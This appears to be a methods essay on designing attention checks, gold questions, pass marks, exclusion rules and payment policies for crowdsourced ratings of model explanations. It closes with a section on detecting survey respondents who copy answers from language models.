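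Rosenzweig and colleagues recommend asking content questions about important material right after people have read it, since later questions test memory as well as attention. Ghafouri and colleagues asked straight away, but respondents could not go back to the text, so the questions still partly tested memory. One explanation they printed includes an argument that the war in Afghanistan was the longest in American history, along with several dates for the Vietnam War. A respondent could judge the tone of that text well without remembering the dates. It would be fairer to ask which earlier war the explanation discusses in most detail. Asking which war was the longest would not work, because respondents could answer from the political statement without reading the explanation. The pass mark of four out of five did at least allow one mistake.

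Only gold questions test whether a rater is judging explanations properly. A rater may know exactly what an explanation says, and so answer the content questions correctly, but still approve every explanation in the batch.

### Comparing gold questions with instructed checks

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of check. They started from a model of an employer who can't see how hard people work, so tests *n* of their answers and pays a bonus to those who pass. In the model, people know about the test and reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. If their effort were fixed at a level above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck would shrink exponentially as the number of checks grew. Because they adjust their effort, the chance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), so going from 25 checks to 100 makes an unlucky failure about 2.4 times less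 likely.

The two requirements follow from this model. More effort doesn't reliably produce a better score if the answer to a check is uncertain. If the checks look different from other questions, people can put effort into only the checks, and the score no longer reflects their ordinary work.

The researchers used a reward model to find items whose answers were certain. A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers to predict which one they would prefer, and it gives each answer a score. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)). They measured certainty as 2 × |*p* − ½|, which is 0 when *p* is ½ and close to 1 when *p* is near 0 or 1. If the first answer scores four points higher than the second, *p* is 0.98 and the certainty is 0.96. The researchers used the items with the highest certainty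 as gold questions.

On most of the six datasets the researchers tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time for the most certain tenth of the items. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the six, so agreement there is weak evidence about people. Even at 90%, one answer in ten could be wrong, which is too many for an answer key. The researchers suggest using the model to make a shortlist and having experts choose from it. The method does remove items where both answers are reasonable and hard to choose between, such as their example about the history of the bed.

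The experiment had 90 participants, recruited on Prolific. Each person completed nine tasks, and in each task they read two answers to a prompt and chose the safer one. Seven were ordinary tasks with fairly clear answers, and two were checks. For half the participants, the checks were two gold questions, for which the reward model's certainty was extremely high. The other half got the same two items with an added line that labeled the item as an attention check and gave the response to select. Everyone knew they would receive a bonus, worth half the base payment, only if they answered the checks correctly.

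The researchers then compared how accurately people did the seven ordinary tasks:

| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed either kind of check did better work than those who failed, and the gap was larger for gold questions. But each half had only 45 people, and the groups that failed were smaller still. The two gaps differ by about 4 points. If ten people failed in each half and individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of that difference would be nearly 8 points. The result is in the direction that Liu and colleagues predicted, but it could easily be due to chance.

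The instructed checks also had a flaw that may have affected the comparison. In the printed version, one prompt asked how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. An added line told participants to select the response that explained how to do it, but their main instruction was to choose the safer response. A careful participant who put the main instruction first would have failed the check. Instructed checks without this conflict might have separated careful participants from careless ones better.

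The experiment also collected preferences between answers rather than ratings of explanations. The ordinary tasks had clear answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy, and the gold questions tested nearly the same skill. When explanations have no clearly correct rating, gold questions may predict the rest of a rater's work less well. The method for selecting gold questions should carry over to explanations more easily. A researcher could have a model rank explanations by how confident it is that they are good or bad, then have several people check the extremes without seeing the model's verdict. A different model should write the explanations, since a model may be confident about its own mistakes.

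## How many checks to use and where to set the pass mark

Some careless respondents pass the checks by guessing right, and some careful ones fail because they slip or read an item differently. How often each of these errors happens depends on the number of checks and the pass mark, which is the smallest number of checks a respondent must get right to stay in the data.

### The chance of passing

Suppose a respondent has the same probability *p* of getting each check right, and that the result of one check doesn't affect the others. The probability of getting at least *k* of *n* checks right is then:

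P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to *n*

Here *n* is the number of checks, *k* is the pass mark, and Σ means adding up the terms for each number of correct answers *i* from *k* to *n*. C(*n*, *i*), which equals *n*!/(*i*!(*n* − *i*)!), is the number of ways to choose which *i* checks the respondent gets right. The rest of the term is the probability of getting those checks right and the others wrong. For a random clicker with three two-option checks, each pattern of right and wrong answers has probability 1/8. Three patterns have exactly two right answers and one has three, so the clicker reaches a pass mark of two with probability 4/8.

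The table compares raters who click at random on two-option checks (*p* = 0.5) with careful raters who get 19 in 20 checks right (*p* = 0.95). The last column assumes that 30% of the pool clicks at random and everyone else is careful.

| Pass mark | Random clickers who pass | Careful raters who pass | Clickers among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 50% | 95% | 18.4% |
| 2 of 2 | 25% | 90.3% | 10.6% |
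| 2 of 3 | 50% | 99.3% | 17.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 18.8% | 97.7% | 7.6% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.02% | 54.0% | 0.02% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If *c* is the share of clickers in the pool, and a clicker passes with probability *A* and a careful rater with probability *B*, then clickers make up *cA*/(*cA* + (1 − *c*)*B*) of the people who pass. With one check, 15% of the pool are clickers who pass and 66.5% are careful raters who pass, so clickers make up 15/81.5, or 18.4%, of those who pass.

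A single check per batch, which Narang and colleagues used, is therefore a weak filter. Requiring raters to pass two of three checks lets just as many random clickers through, but it excludes fewer than 1% of careful raters instead of 5%. That suits a pool with few careless people. The surveys in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) and *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) both used this pass mark, and the second excluded only 12 of 2,171 people.

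A long test needs a pass mark that allows a few mistakes. Requiring raters to pass all 12 checks removes almost every clicker, but it also removes 46% of careful raters. If the pass mark is 10 of 12, 98.0% of careful raters pass, along with 1.9% of clickers, who then make up 0.8% of the people kept.

The same percentage pass mark can be strict or lenient depending on the number of checks. *SemStyle* (2018) required workers judging image captions on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower to get at least 70% of the known-answer questions right. With three checks, a worker would need all three right, and 14% of careful raters would fail. With ten two-option checks, a worker would need at least seven right, and 17% of random clickers would pass.

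### Respondents who favor one answer

The formula doesn't describe a worker who says "yes" to everything. That worker would get twelve out of twelve if every correct answer were "yes". In a workshop talk, Ipeirotis (2011) showed a real example, a worker who labeled almost every website "G". He estimated that the worker correctly labeled 99.9% of the G sites and mislabeled 99.2% of the X sites.

Raters who always answer "yes" will fail only if "yes" is the correct answer to fewer checks than the pass mark requires. The same applies to raters who always answer "no". A pass mark of two out of three can't exclude both groups, because one of the answers must be correct at least twice. With that mark, "no" should be the correct answer to two of the three checks, because always answering "yes" is more common. A pass mark of four out of five can exclude both groups if one answer is correct for three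 checks and the other for two.

Some rating forms offer four options: yes, weak yes, weak no and no. If only "yes" counts as correct, a random clicker gets a check right 25% of the time. Accepting "weak yes" as well raises this to 50%. The random clicker's chance of passing overall then rises from 6.3% to 25% if the pass mark is two of two checks, and from 15.6% to 50% if it is two of three.

Strict scoring, which accepts only "yes", penalizes careful raters who avoid the ends of a scale. If they choose "yes" 80% of the time and "weak yes" 15% of the time, strict scoring cuts their chance of passing two checks out of two from 90% to 64%. It seems better to accept "weak yes" and add checks. With six checks and a pass mark of five, 97% of these raters would pass, compared with 11% of random clickers.

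### Careful people who fail

Saravanos and colleagues' study of highly rated Mechanical Turk workers shows how much the pass mark matters. Besides the logic and effort statements, they set a minimum time of 70% of the survey's expected length. When a single failure counted as inattention, 126 of the 564 workers (22.3%) were inattentive. The researchers calculated that excluding only people who failed more than one check would reduce this to 26 workers (4.6%).

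Even 26 seems too high for the number of workers who failed more than one check. The 126 workers who failed any check had 152 failures between them, 26 more than one each. Six of them failed all three checks, which accounts for 12 of the extra failures. The other 14 came from workers who failed exactly two, which makes 20 workers in total, or 3.5%.

By the same arithmetic, 74 of the 126 failed only the effort statements, which an attentive but modest worker might also fail. Workers who had more experience with the technology in the survey were more likely to pass, so the checks may partly have measured interest in the subject. The true share of inattentive workers could therefore be well below 22.3%, but the lenient figure may be too low, because a careless worker can fail one check and pass the others.

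Silber reported in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* that 61% of respondents who failed an instructed check seemed to have done so deliberately. A more lenient pass mark may not help them pass, since someone who objects to one instruction will probably object to the next. Explaining the check might, because more respondents passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for it.

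### Choosing the numbers from a pilot

The values of 0.95 and 0.5 in the table are assumptions, and a pilot can replace them. If 20 colleagues answer six checks each and get 114 of the 120 right, *p* for careful raters is about 0.95. A small paid trial can then show the share of clickers. If paid raters get 81.5% of the checks right, and clickers get half right, that share is (0.95 − 0.815)/(0.95 − 0.5), or 30%. This overestimates the share if the colleagues are more careful than ordinary careful raters.

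The researcher then has to decide how much of each error to accept. Suppose the test may reject at most 5% of careful raters, and clickers may make up at most 5% of the people kept. The shortest test that meets both limits has six checks and requires at least five correct answers. With this test, 96.7% of careful raters pass, and clickers make up 4.6% of the people kept. The correct answer should be "yes" for three of the checks and "no" for the other three.

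If careful raters get only 90% of the checks right, meeting the same limits takes eleven checks with a pass mark of eight. Unclear questions therefore add five checks per rater, so it makes sense to rewrite the items that careful people miss before adding more.

Checks can differ greatly in difficulty. Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues (2019), in *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys*, gave 2,526 Americans eight checks, and pass rates ranged from 25% to 90%. The hardest were separate questions with instructions to choose an unusual answer, and they helped distinguish highly attentive people from moderately attentive ones. The easier checks were lines in a grid of opinion questions, such as "Two is greater than one", and were better at identifying the least attentive people.

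Two checks of each type measured attention nearly as well as all eight. But researchers who only want to remove careless respondents should use easy checks, and Berinsky and colleagues recommend the grid items. At least 42% of the sample failed each of the four harder checks, so screening on one of those would remove many people who could have rated explanations well.

Researchers can also estimate the error rates without knowing who was careful. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, prove that three imperfect checks are enough under certain assumptions. Three checks have eight possible patterns of passes and failures. The shares of people with each pattern add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of attentive people, and the pass rates of attentive and inattentive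 people on each check. Two checks would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

Nakamura and Imai applied the method to an experiment in which 2,454 people were assigned to read tips on spotting false news and answer three questions about them. About 82% got any given question right on the first attempt, but only 65.6% got all three right. Nakamura and Imai estimated that 83.6% had taken in the tips, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Requiring three correct answers would therefore have excluded at least a fifth of the people who had taken in the tips.

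These figures are consistent with a pass rate of about 92% per question for people who took in the tips and 33% for everyone else. Requiring two correct answers out of three would then keep 98% of the people who took in the tips and 25% of the others. Requiring all three would keep 78% and 4%. Two of three looks like the better choice because there are so few inattentive people to begin with that they would make up only about 5% of those kept.

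The method needs a fairly large pilot. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it usually does, 100 people would give a standard error of about 7 points. The method also assumes that, among people with the same attentiveness and background characteristics such as age, failing one check is unrelated to failing another. Gold questions may violate this assumption because raters who judge the label instead of the explanation are paying attention but fail all the "no" items together. A model with only two groups, attentive and inattentive, can't classify these raters properly.

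The correlations between checks are worth examining even in a small pilot. Under the same assumption, if two checks are uncorrelated in a pool that contains both attentive and inattentive people, at least one of them doesn't distinguish the two groups. The researcher should replace it before setting the pass mark.

### The cost in rater time

Instructed checks are cheap. At the 7.5 seconds per survey question that Saravanos and colleagues allowed, five checks take about 38 seconds, or 8 cents at Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour. A gold question takes as long as a real item because the rater has to read the input and the explanation. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), a study of what people infer about typical events, the commonsense experiment had six checks per batch, which was 20% of the questions in the 30-question pilot batches and 12% in the later 50-question batches.

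The researcher must also replace the people who fail, and sometimes has to pay them too. The main experiment in *Hey, guess what* needed 540 participants who passed the checks, and 634 people attempted it. In studies of five minutes or longer, Prolific lets researchers reject a participant and withhold payment for failed attention checks only after at least two failures. If a study had two checks with two options each, only a quarter of people clicking at random would fail both.

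Suppose each batch has ten real items, every question takes the same time, and the researcher pays every rater. In the pool from the table, each rating that survives the filter costs as much as 1.35 answers with one check per batch, 2.0 with a pass mark of four out of five checks, and 5.8 with a pass mark of twelve out of twelve. The last figure is high mainly because the filter discards paid work from many careful raters.

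Scoring the checks across several batches requires far fewer answers per rating. A rater who completes five batches with one check in each has answered five checks, so the researcher can require four of five correct with about 1.5 answers per rating. However, failing a rater then removes 50 ratings at once, and someone who is careless in only one batch will probably pass.

*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, gives a rule of thumb for the number of checks when workers make numerical estimates, such as guesses of prices. In these tasks, researchers can use the checks to correct each worker's tendency to guess too high or too low. If a worker answers *T* questions and *n* of them are checks, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to (1 + 1/*n*)/(*T* − *n*). More checks give a better measure of the worker's bias but leave fewer answers for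 the real questions. The best *n* is slightly below the square root of *T*, or about nine checks in 100 questions, six in 50, and two in ten.

This is only a rough guide for yes/no ratings, because correcting a worker's bias is a different problem from deciding whom to exclude. Two checks in a batch of ten may be enough to adjust someone's price estimates. But requiring workers to pass both checks would still let through a quarter of random clickers and exclude nearly 10% of careful raters.

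## Discarding failed, blank and careless responses

When a rater misses the pass mark, the researcher has to decide whether to discard a single answer, one batch, or everything the person submitted. Blank answers and suspiciously fast work require the same decision. The researcher may still owe the rater money for discarded answers, even when there was good reason to discard them.

### Removing a batch and rating it again

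If a rater failed one check or left one answer blank, Narang and colleagues discarded all ten ratings in the batch and had someone else rate it. They needed 50 complete batches per dataset to get five ratings for each of 100 explanations.

This rule is easy to describe and to copy. Every explanation ends up with the same number of ratings, and five yes/no votes can't tie. The main weakness is that each batch is judged separately. A random clicker who submits five batches, each with one two-option check, will pass about half of them, so around 25 worthless ratings stay in the data.

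Discarding all of a rater's work after one failed check would be too harsh. If careful raters get 19 in 20 checks right, 23% of them will fail at least one of five checks, and the researcher will lose 50 ratings from each of those raters. A compromise is to discard only the batch after one failure and all of the rater's work after two. About 81% of random clickers would then lose all their work, compared with 2.3% of careful raters.

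How much to discard depends on how many of the rater's answers the problem affects. A blank affects only one answer. A failed check suggests that the rater wasn't reading at that point in the batch. Someone who fails the practice round probably never understood the task, in which case none of their ratings are worth keeping.

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* asked each worker to rate how important 150 highlighted words had been to a model. It excluded the 12 of 76 workers who failed any of three checks, which removed 1,800 ratings. If careful workers failed 5% of checks, about 11 of the 76 would have been excluded by accident, so 12 failures alone would be weak evidence of carelessness. But all 36 workers in the second experiment passed, which would happen only 0.4% of the time at that rate. Careful workers therefore probably fail fewer than 5% of checks,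 and most of the 12 were probably careless.

The researchers then dropped the 1.8% of individual ratings that were implausibly fast or were for very long words. They give the cutoff for speed as one minute, which is probably a mistake, since 150 ratings at a minute each would take two and a half hours. They also left out 11.7% of ratings because the word was first or last in its sentence and so lacked a neighbor on one side. They rightly reported this exclusion separately, since it has nothing to do with careless work.

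### Why raters leave blanks

Narang and colleagues treated a blank as seriously as a failed check, but blanks have different causes. A rater who overlooks a question leaves a single gap in an unpredictable place, while one who quits partway leaves every later question blank.

Other raters skip an explanation because they can't make sense of it. One commonsense item in Narang and colleagues' data asked what a girl thought boys had. The answer was "cooties", and the human-written explanation was "american horror comedy film directed", which seems to come from a description of a film called *Cooties*. A careful rater could easily leave the rating blank, unsure whether the explanation was wrong or the form was broken.

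Comparing raters helps tell these cases apart. If five raters each skip 2% of explanations by accident, two or more will skip the same explanation about 0.4% of the time, or less than once in a set of 100. The researcher should read any explanation that two or more raters left blank.

Accidentally skipping one item out of ten is no reason to distrust a rater's other nine answers. A rater who gave up may have started losing interest earlier, so the last few answers before the gap are worth checking. Shuffling the items for each rater helps, because otherwise the explanations at the end of each batch lose the most ratings. Some raters who stop early also withdraw their consent, and Prolific asks researchers to delete the data of those who do.

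A blank from a baffled rater is different because it says something about the explanation. Deleting it amounts to deleting an unfavorable judgement.

### What blanks cost and how they bias a score

Removing a whole batch for one blank discards many completed answers. If raters leave 2% of answers blank at random, a batch of ten items with one question each is complete with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the researcher removes 18.3% of batches. For every 100 answers requested, about 16 completed answers are thrown away along with the two blanks. If each item has two questions, as on Narang and colleagues' form for sentence pairs, 33% of batches will be incomplete.

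A study that needs 50 complete batches would have to collect about 61, even if nobody failed a check. If the researcher kept the partial batches instead, only about ten of the 500 ratings would be missing, and one or two extra batches of those items would fill the gaps.

Blanks also bias the result if raters skip bad explanations more often than good ones. Suppose that 60% of the explanations are good, and that raters skip 2% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 requested ratings, the researcher gets 588 for good explanations and 360 for bad ones, so 62.0% of the rated explanations are good. If raters skipped 30% of the bad ones, the figure would be 67.7%. A model whose bad explanations are so incomprehensible that raters skip them could therefore score higher than one whose bad explanations are clearly wrong.

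The result depends on how the researcher handles the blanks. The table uses the 2% and 10% skipping rates and assumes that raters judge correctly whenever they do answer:

| Treatment of blanks | Share of explanations rated good |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 62.0% |
| Require an answer, so that people who would have skipped guess at random | 61.4% |
| Count every blank as "not good" | 58.8% |
| Collect new ratings until every explanation has a full set | 60.0% |

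Requiring an answer prevents accidental blanks, because the form flags any question the rater has skipped. But it also forces a confused rater to guess or abandon the task, and the researcher cannot tell the guesses from real judgements.

A "cannot judge" option solves that problem. It gives lazy raters an easy way through the task, but gold questions have clear answers, so the researcher can count "cannot judge" as wrong there. Whether it should count against a real explanation depends on the study. If the study measures whether ordinary readers find an explanation helpful, an explanation they can't follow has failed. If the input is a legal contract and the rater knows no law, the rater may be unable to judge even a good explanation. The researcher should decide how to count these responses before seeing the results, and report how often raters chose the option for each model.

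Collecting new ratings gives the right answer in the table only because every explanation there has enough people willing to judge it correctly. Suppose 30% of raters can't make sense of an explanation and skip it, and 60% of the rest approve it, so 42% of all raters approve it. If the researcher keeps replacing the raters who skip, the five final ratings all come from people who thought they understood the explanation, and a majority of them will approve it 68% of the time. If the raters who skipped had been kept and counted as not approving, a majority would have approved it only 35% of the time.

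For most rating studies, it seems best to require an answer and offer a "cannot judge" option. If a technical fault leaves a gap, the researcher can keep the rest of the batch and collect only the missing rating. Narang and colleagues' rule is simpler to run and loses little data when blanks are rare.

### Rules about time and patterns

Researchers can also look for signs of careless work in how long people took and which buttons they pressed, as well as in failed checks and blank answers. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a full set of rules for spotting careless work on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit in a vision model and nine that did the opposite, then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more. After at least five practice trials, each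 person did 40 real trials mixed with five catch trials, which had obvious answers.

The rules were a revision of an earlier set. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, had shown people two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different part of each, and asked which copy activated the unit more. That experiment was shorter, with 18 real trials and three catch trials. The table gives the limits for participants who had example images to learn from:

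| Rule | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at the practice trials | At most 5 | At most 3 |
| Time spent on the instructions | At least 20 seconds | At least 15 seconds |
| Total time | 90 to 900 seconds | 135 to 2,500 seconds |
| Catch trials answered correctly | At least 2 of 3 | At least 4 of 5 |
| One-sided answering | At least one answer on the less-used side | Same position in at most 90% of trials |

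The later rules are stricter about catch trials, cutting a random clicker's chance of passing from 50% to about 19%. They are also stricter about practice, although the 2023 paper gives the limit as two attempts in the main text and three in the appendix. Anyone who copies a rule like this should write it down once, with a number, before collecting data. The 2021 researchers set all their criteria in advance.

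The lower limit on total time is very lenient. Someone who spent 15 seconds on the instructions and finished in 135 seconds would have had 2.4 seconds for each of 50 trials. The limit probably excludes only people who barely looked at the images, which is sensible because some people work quickly.

The upper limit is harder to justify. The pay of $2.79 at a target of $15 an hour implies a task of about 11 minutes, and the researchers discarded responses from anyone who took more than about 42 minutes, because they had probably been interrupted. But someone who is interrupted can still give good answers afterwards. The researchers recorded a reaction time for every trial, so they could have dropped only the trial with the long pause.

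The rule against one-sided answering works well in this task. If the correct image is equally likely to be in either position, an honest participant would choose the same position in more than 90% of trials in fewer than one in ten million sessions. The rule would work badly for yes/no ratings of explanations. If 90% of the explanations are good, 43% of perfectly accurate raters would fail because they would say "yes" to more than 45 out of 50. A researcher who wants to use a pattern rule on yes/no ratings should first calculate how often an honest rater would break it.

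Some rules discard contradictory answers. In *Identification of Regulatory Requirements Relevant to Business Processes*, Sai, Sadiq and colleagues (2024) asked Mechanical Turk workers which parts of a business process a piece of regulation applied to, and discarded responses that marked a text both as "Not relevant" and as relevant to something. A form for rating explanations could likewise check for people who say that an explanation contains no reason and also that it fully justifies the label. The options have to be clear, or the rule will discard responses from people who understood the words differently.

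Sai and colleagues also included an option that read "Do not click on this option at any time", and they logged whether a worker had ever clicked on it. This check takes raters almost no time, but a worker who clicks the option by accident and corrects the mistake at once still fails. Using the final selection would be fairer. Logs can also record keystrokes and pasted text, which are more useful than clicks for detecting chatbots.

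Speed and attention checks miss many bad respondents. In a 2020 study of online polls, Pew Research Center found that 76% of the respondents it had classed as bogus passed both an attention check and a test for answering too fast. Together, the two checks removed 29% of bogus cases from opt-in and address-recruited panels, but only 7% from a crowdsourced sample. One possible reason is that some of these respondents read English poorly and work on several tasks at once, which slows them down. A minimum response time won't catch them, and a maximum would also remove people who were interrupted.

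### Counting what each rule removed

Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 trials in 2023, and 76,000 of them (57%) passed every rule. Of the 57,310 rejected trials (43%), 10,570 failed only because the worker had taken part before, which is not a sign of carelessness. The researchers had meant to prevent repeat participation, since people get better with practice, but a technical problem let some workers in again. The other 46,740 rejected trials, or 35% of the total, broke at least one other rule.

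The word "only" matters in that count because a worker can break two rules, for example by taking part twice and failing the catch trials. A researcher who applies the rules one after another will count the removal under whichever rule came first. With fixed limits, the order affects the number reported for each rule but not which responses are kept, so a paper should either state the order or report how many responses broke each rule and how many broke only that rule.

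The order in which responses are discarded can change the final data when a cutoff is calculated from the other responses. Suppose a researcher removes anyone who is much faster than average. A few people who left the page open overnight will raise the average and the spread of completion times, so it matters whether the researcher removes them first. A sensible order is to remove duplicates and technical faults, then responses from people who failed the practice rounds or checks, and finally individual answers that are blank or too fast. The researcher can then see which explanations need new ratings.

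Zimmermann and colleagues also released the rejected trials with the rest of the dataset, so anyone who thinks 2,500 seconds is a bad limit can rerun the analysis with another. Most rating studies could do the same with little effort.

### Discarding data and refusing pay

On Mechanical Turk, to "reject" work meant to refuse payment for it. Papers often use the same word for leaving data out of an analysis. The 2023 vision study calls its exclusions rejections but does not make clear whether the workers were paid. Using "discard" for data and "reject" only for refusing payment is clearer.

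Several researchers have paid for data they discarded. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, the 12 excluded workers received full pay. Zimmermann and colleagues paid everyone who completed the 2021 experiment. Sai and colleagues applied their checks after the work was finished, paid all the workers, and reposted the failed tasks.

Mechanical Turk's rules allowed researchers to be less generous. Its *Participation Agreement* barred them from rejecting work "without good cause" and cancelled payment for rejected work. Researchers owned the work as soon as the worker had done it, so they could refuse to pay for answers and still own them. Amazon Web Services' *Approving and rejecting work* advised rejecting only people who were clearly making no effort, and described penalizing workers for unclear instructions or honest misunderstandings as inappropriate.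 Researchers could reverse a rejection within 30 days.

These rules lapsed when the platform closed in September 2026, but Prolific's still apply. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* lists valid and invalid reasons, and many good reasons for discarding data are not good enough for refusing pay:

| Reason for discarding the data | Can the researcher refuse to pay? |
|---|---|
| Failed two valid attention checks in a study of five minutes or more | Yes |
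| Scored badly on gold questions | Probably not |
| Left a rating blank on a form that allowed it | No |
| Finished at least three standard deviations faster than the mean | Yes |
| Spent too little time on the instructions page | No |
| Finished slowly | No |
| Failed a comprehension check twice | No, but the researcher can ask the person to return the submission |

The entry for gold questions is an interpretation. The two kinds of attention check that Prolific accepts are an explicit instruction and a nonsensical statement with a scale for agreeing or disagreeing. A mismatched explanation with yes and no buttons is neither of these. It looks more like what Prolific calls an internal measure, such as accuracy below a threshold the researcher chose, and researchers have to pay people who fail one. Researchers who want both a good test of understanding and the right to refuse pay should include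 at least two instructed checks beside the gold questions.

Skipping a crucial question is a valid reason for rejection only if the form required an answer. This rarely applies, because a working form won't accept a blank for a required question. Demographic questions never count as crucial, since participants have a right to withhold that information. If someone completes only part of a study, the researcher can ask them to return the submission, which opens the place to another participant. Prolific suggests considering partial payment if a technical problem was the cause.

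The speed rule can make it impossible to reject anyone, because its cutoff is three standard deviations below the mean time. In Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 study, participants whose data were kept took 397 seconds on average in the conditions with example images, with a standard deviation of 146. The cutoff would therefore have been minus 41 seconds. The researchers' own minimum of 90 seconds was only 2.1 standard deviations below the mean. On Prolific, they could have discarded data from anyone faster than that but would still have had to pay them.

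CloudResearch argues for rejecting more people because, if researchers pay everyone, careless workers keep their good records and go on to spoil other studies. The company lists giving the same answer throughout as a valid reason for rejection, but adds that such answers are sometimes completely reasonable.

But refusing pay after one failed check would hurt many careful raters. If 30% of raters click at random and the rest get 95% of two-option checks right, 19% of those who fail a single check are careful raters, compared with only 2.3% of those who fail two out of two. This is a good argument for Prolific's rule that researchers running longer studies can refuse pay only after at least two failed checks.

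Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) recommends classifying responses as almost certainly fraudulent, suspicious but ambiguous, or apparently legitimate. Its signs of near-certain fraud include impossible completion times, duplicate identifiers and bursts of nearly identical submissions. It warns that wrongly withholding pay from a real participant is an ethical harm, and tells researchers to follow any payment conditions in their consent form. A cautious researcher would refuse pay only for near-certain fraud and, where the platform allows it, clear lack of effort. Paying someone whose response is ambiguous usually costs a few dollars, and the researcher can still exclude their answers.

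### Recruiting enough people

A study that needs *N* usable participants and expects to keep a share *r* of its recruits has to recruit about *N*/*r* people. This share varies widely. The two experiments on highlighted words kept 84% and 100% of their workers, while the 2023 vision study kept 57% of its trials. If the vision study paid for every session, each usable session cost about $4.89 instead of $2.79. A small pilot on the same platform gives a better estimate of *r* than any of these figures.

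Dividing the target by *r*, the share of participants kept, gives a number that reaches the target only on average. A researcher who needs 100 people and expects to keep 80% would recruit 125, but the chance of ending up with at least 100 is only about 55%. Recruiting 135 raises it to about 96%. It is usually cheaper to recruit in stages, as Zimmermann and colleagues did in 2023, when they kept adding people until 63 had passed for each model and condition. The researcher has to choose the target number of valid participants in advance, because checking the scores after each stage and stopping when they look good will bias the result.

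In 2021 the same group posted each task at most three times to limit the cost. That is reasonable when few people fail, but if 43% of submissions failed, all three attempts would fail for about 8% of tasks, leaving those tasks without a usable response.

A study also needs enough ratings for each explanation, and recruiting extra people doesn't guarantee that. Suppose each rating has an 80% chance of being kept and every explanation needs five. If the researcher collects six ratings for each, 34% of the explanations will still fall short. With seven, 15% will. Collecting five, applying the rules, and then requesting new ratings only for explanations that have fewer than five left is more efficient.

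Some explanations will end up with six or seven valid ratings, because the new batches also contain items that were already complete. If the plan was to take the majority of five ratings, the researcher can use the first five valid ones to arrive. Choosing among them later would let the researcher pick the votes that favor the model.

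## Respondents who answer with a language model

Researchers who use gold questions and instructed checks assume that a rater who gets the easy items right also judged the other items. This assumption fails when the rater copies the answers from a language model. Models follow written instructions and solve easy items well, and any current model can tell that an explanation about an organisation's programs has nothing to do with bowling. Researchers designed these checks to catch human error, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, found in 2025 that an automated respondent could pass nearly all the standard checks, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*.

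Filtering raters by their answers to checks can raise the share who answer with a language model. Suppose half of a pool rates carefully, 30% click at random and 20% copy a model's answers, and that the model and the careful raters both get 95% of the checks right. Requiring at least four correct answers out of five removes most of the random clickers, so the share of raters who copy a model rises from 20% to 26%.

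An agent is software that operates the browser by itself and can complete a whole study. A tool that detects agents may miss a person with a chatbot open in another window.

### Looking for traces in a survey

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of language model use among 250 survey respondents in July and August 2025. The survey asked about privacy and drones, using both multiple-choice and written questions. All respondents had approval rates above 98%.

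| Version of the survey | Platform | People | Suspected of using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes, with copy and paste disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5%, judged by other signs |

The researchers recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. In the first four groups, they suspected model use if someone copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, or pasted at least once for every written question. They also counted anyone who admitted using a model. On Mechanical Turk, 19 of the 49 people in the ordinary version admitted it. Nobody on Prolific did, although the researchers suspected five people there because of their pasting.

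Answers suspected of coming from a language model were longer and more polished. The suspected users also answered two open-ended checks differently from other people. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of the suspected users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people wrote "round" or "circle". When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 people.

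Some other signals were of little use. Suspected model users took a median of about ten minutes, against six for other respondents, so a rule against fast responses would not have caught them. Classifying respondents by how often they switched tabs was correct for 79.9% of them, only slightly better than the 76.9% that would have come from assuming nobody used a model.

Xu and Malkin didn't know who had used a model, and they worked out their rules by inspecting the same responses they then classified. Their comparison also mixes up model use with platform, because 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, whereas 145 of the other 153 people came from Prolific. The preference for dinner with Alan Turing may well come from a chatbot, but some of the other differences could be differences between Mechanical Turk and Prolific workers.

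Only 67% of respondents suspected of using a language model passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of other respondents, even though three commercial models answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used a model for the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, gold questions would still catch many of them.

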